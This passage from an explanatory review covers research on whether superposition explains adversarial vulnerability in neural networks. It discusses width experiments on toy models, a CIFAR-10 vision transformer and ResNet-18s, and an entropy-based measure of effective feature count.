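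The toy autoencoders were more vulnerable when the data was sparser, as the superposition explanation predicts. But they had five times as many features as dimensions, so features had to share dimensions, which was certain to affect vulnerability. None of these experiments varied sparsity in a network with enough dimensions for every feature, where dense mixtures could be the main cause of vulnerability.

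### What happens in wider networks

More dimensions greatly improved robust accuracy in the toy classification task, from 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions to 87.2% with ten classes in five. Stevinson and colleagues then tried something similar on CIFAR-10, putting a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer and varying its width. The last column of the table shows, as a correlation, how well the overlap between class vectors predicts which other classes' scores a perturbation raises or lowers.

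| Dimensions for ten classes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l-infinity radius 2/255 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

Crowding clearly shapes the perturbations, but widening the layer until every class had its own dimension raised robust accuracy by only about two points, while clean accuracy rose by more than 30. Stevinson and colleagues present the flat robust accuracy as evidence that vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. The result also shows that crowding in this layer is not the main reason the transformer is vulnerable. Earlier layers may still be crowded, or the cause may be something else. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not necessary.

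Widening a whole network is a less conclusive test, because the network may use the extra width to store more features. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) compared adversarially trained networks of different widths. With the same weight on the part of the loss that penalises unstable predictions, wider networks had higher clean accuracy, but attacks changed their predictions more easily. Increasing that weight along with the width allowed wide networks to become more robust. The result at fixed weight counts against the simple prediction that width reduces fragility, unless the wider networks also stored more features.

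Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured this directly. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and computed each dictionary direction's share pᵢ of the total activation. The effective number of features is

F = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ )

F is 50 if 50 directions have equal shares, and close to 1 if one direction dominates. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition.

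Whether adversarial training raised or lowered the number of effective features, F, depended on the width of the network and the difficulty of the task. If adversarial training works by reducing superposition, F should fall in every network. On MNIST, F fell in networks with one hidden layer of eight neurons but rose in those with 512 neurons, even with all ten classes. In a ResNet-18 of normal width trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers but rose to up to four times its previous value in the late layers. At a quarter of the width, F no longer rose in the late layers.

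These results seem to conflict with the lower superposition that Gorton and Lewis inferred in ResNet-18s. The harder task could explain the difference, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes, but the two groups also measured different things. Bereska and colleagues warn that F depends on how they train the sparse autoencoder and is better for comparing networks than for counting features.

The increase in feature count in wide networks is a problem for both accounts, because superposition theory predicted a decrease and the purification principle hardly allows for new features. The count may rise because cleaner features are easier for the sparse autoencoder to tell apart. Bereska and colleagues suggest training a single sparse autoencoder on both a clean-trained and an adversarially trained network, which could show whether the extra features are new or are variants of old ones.
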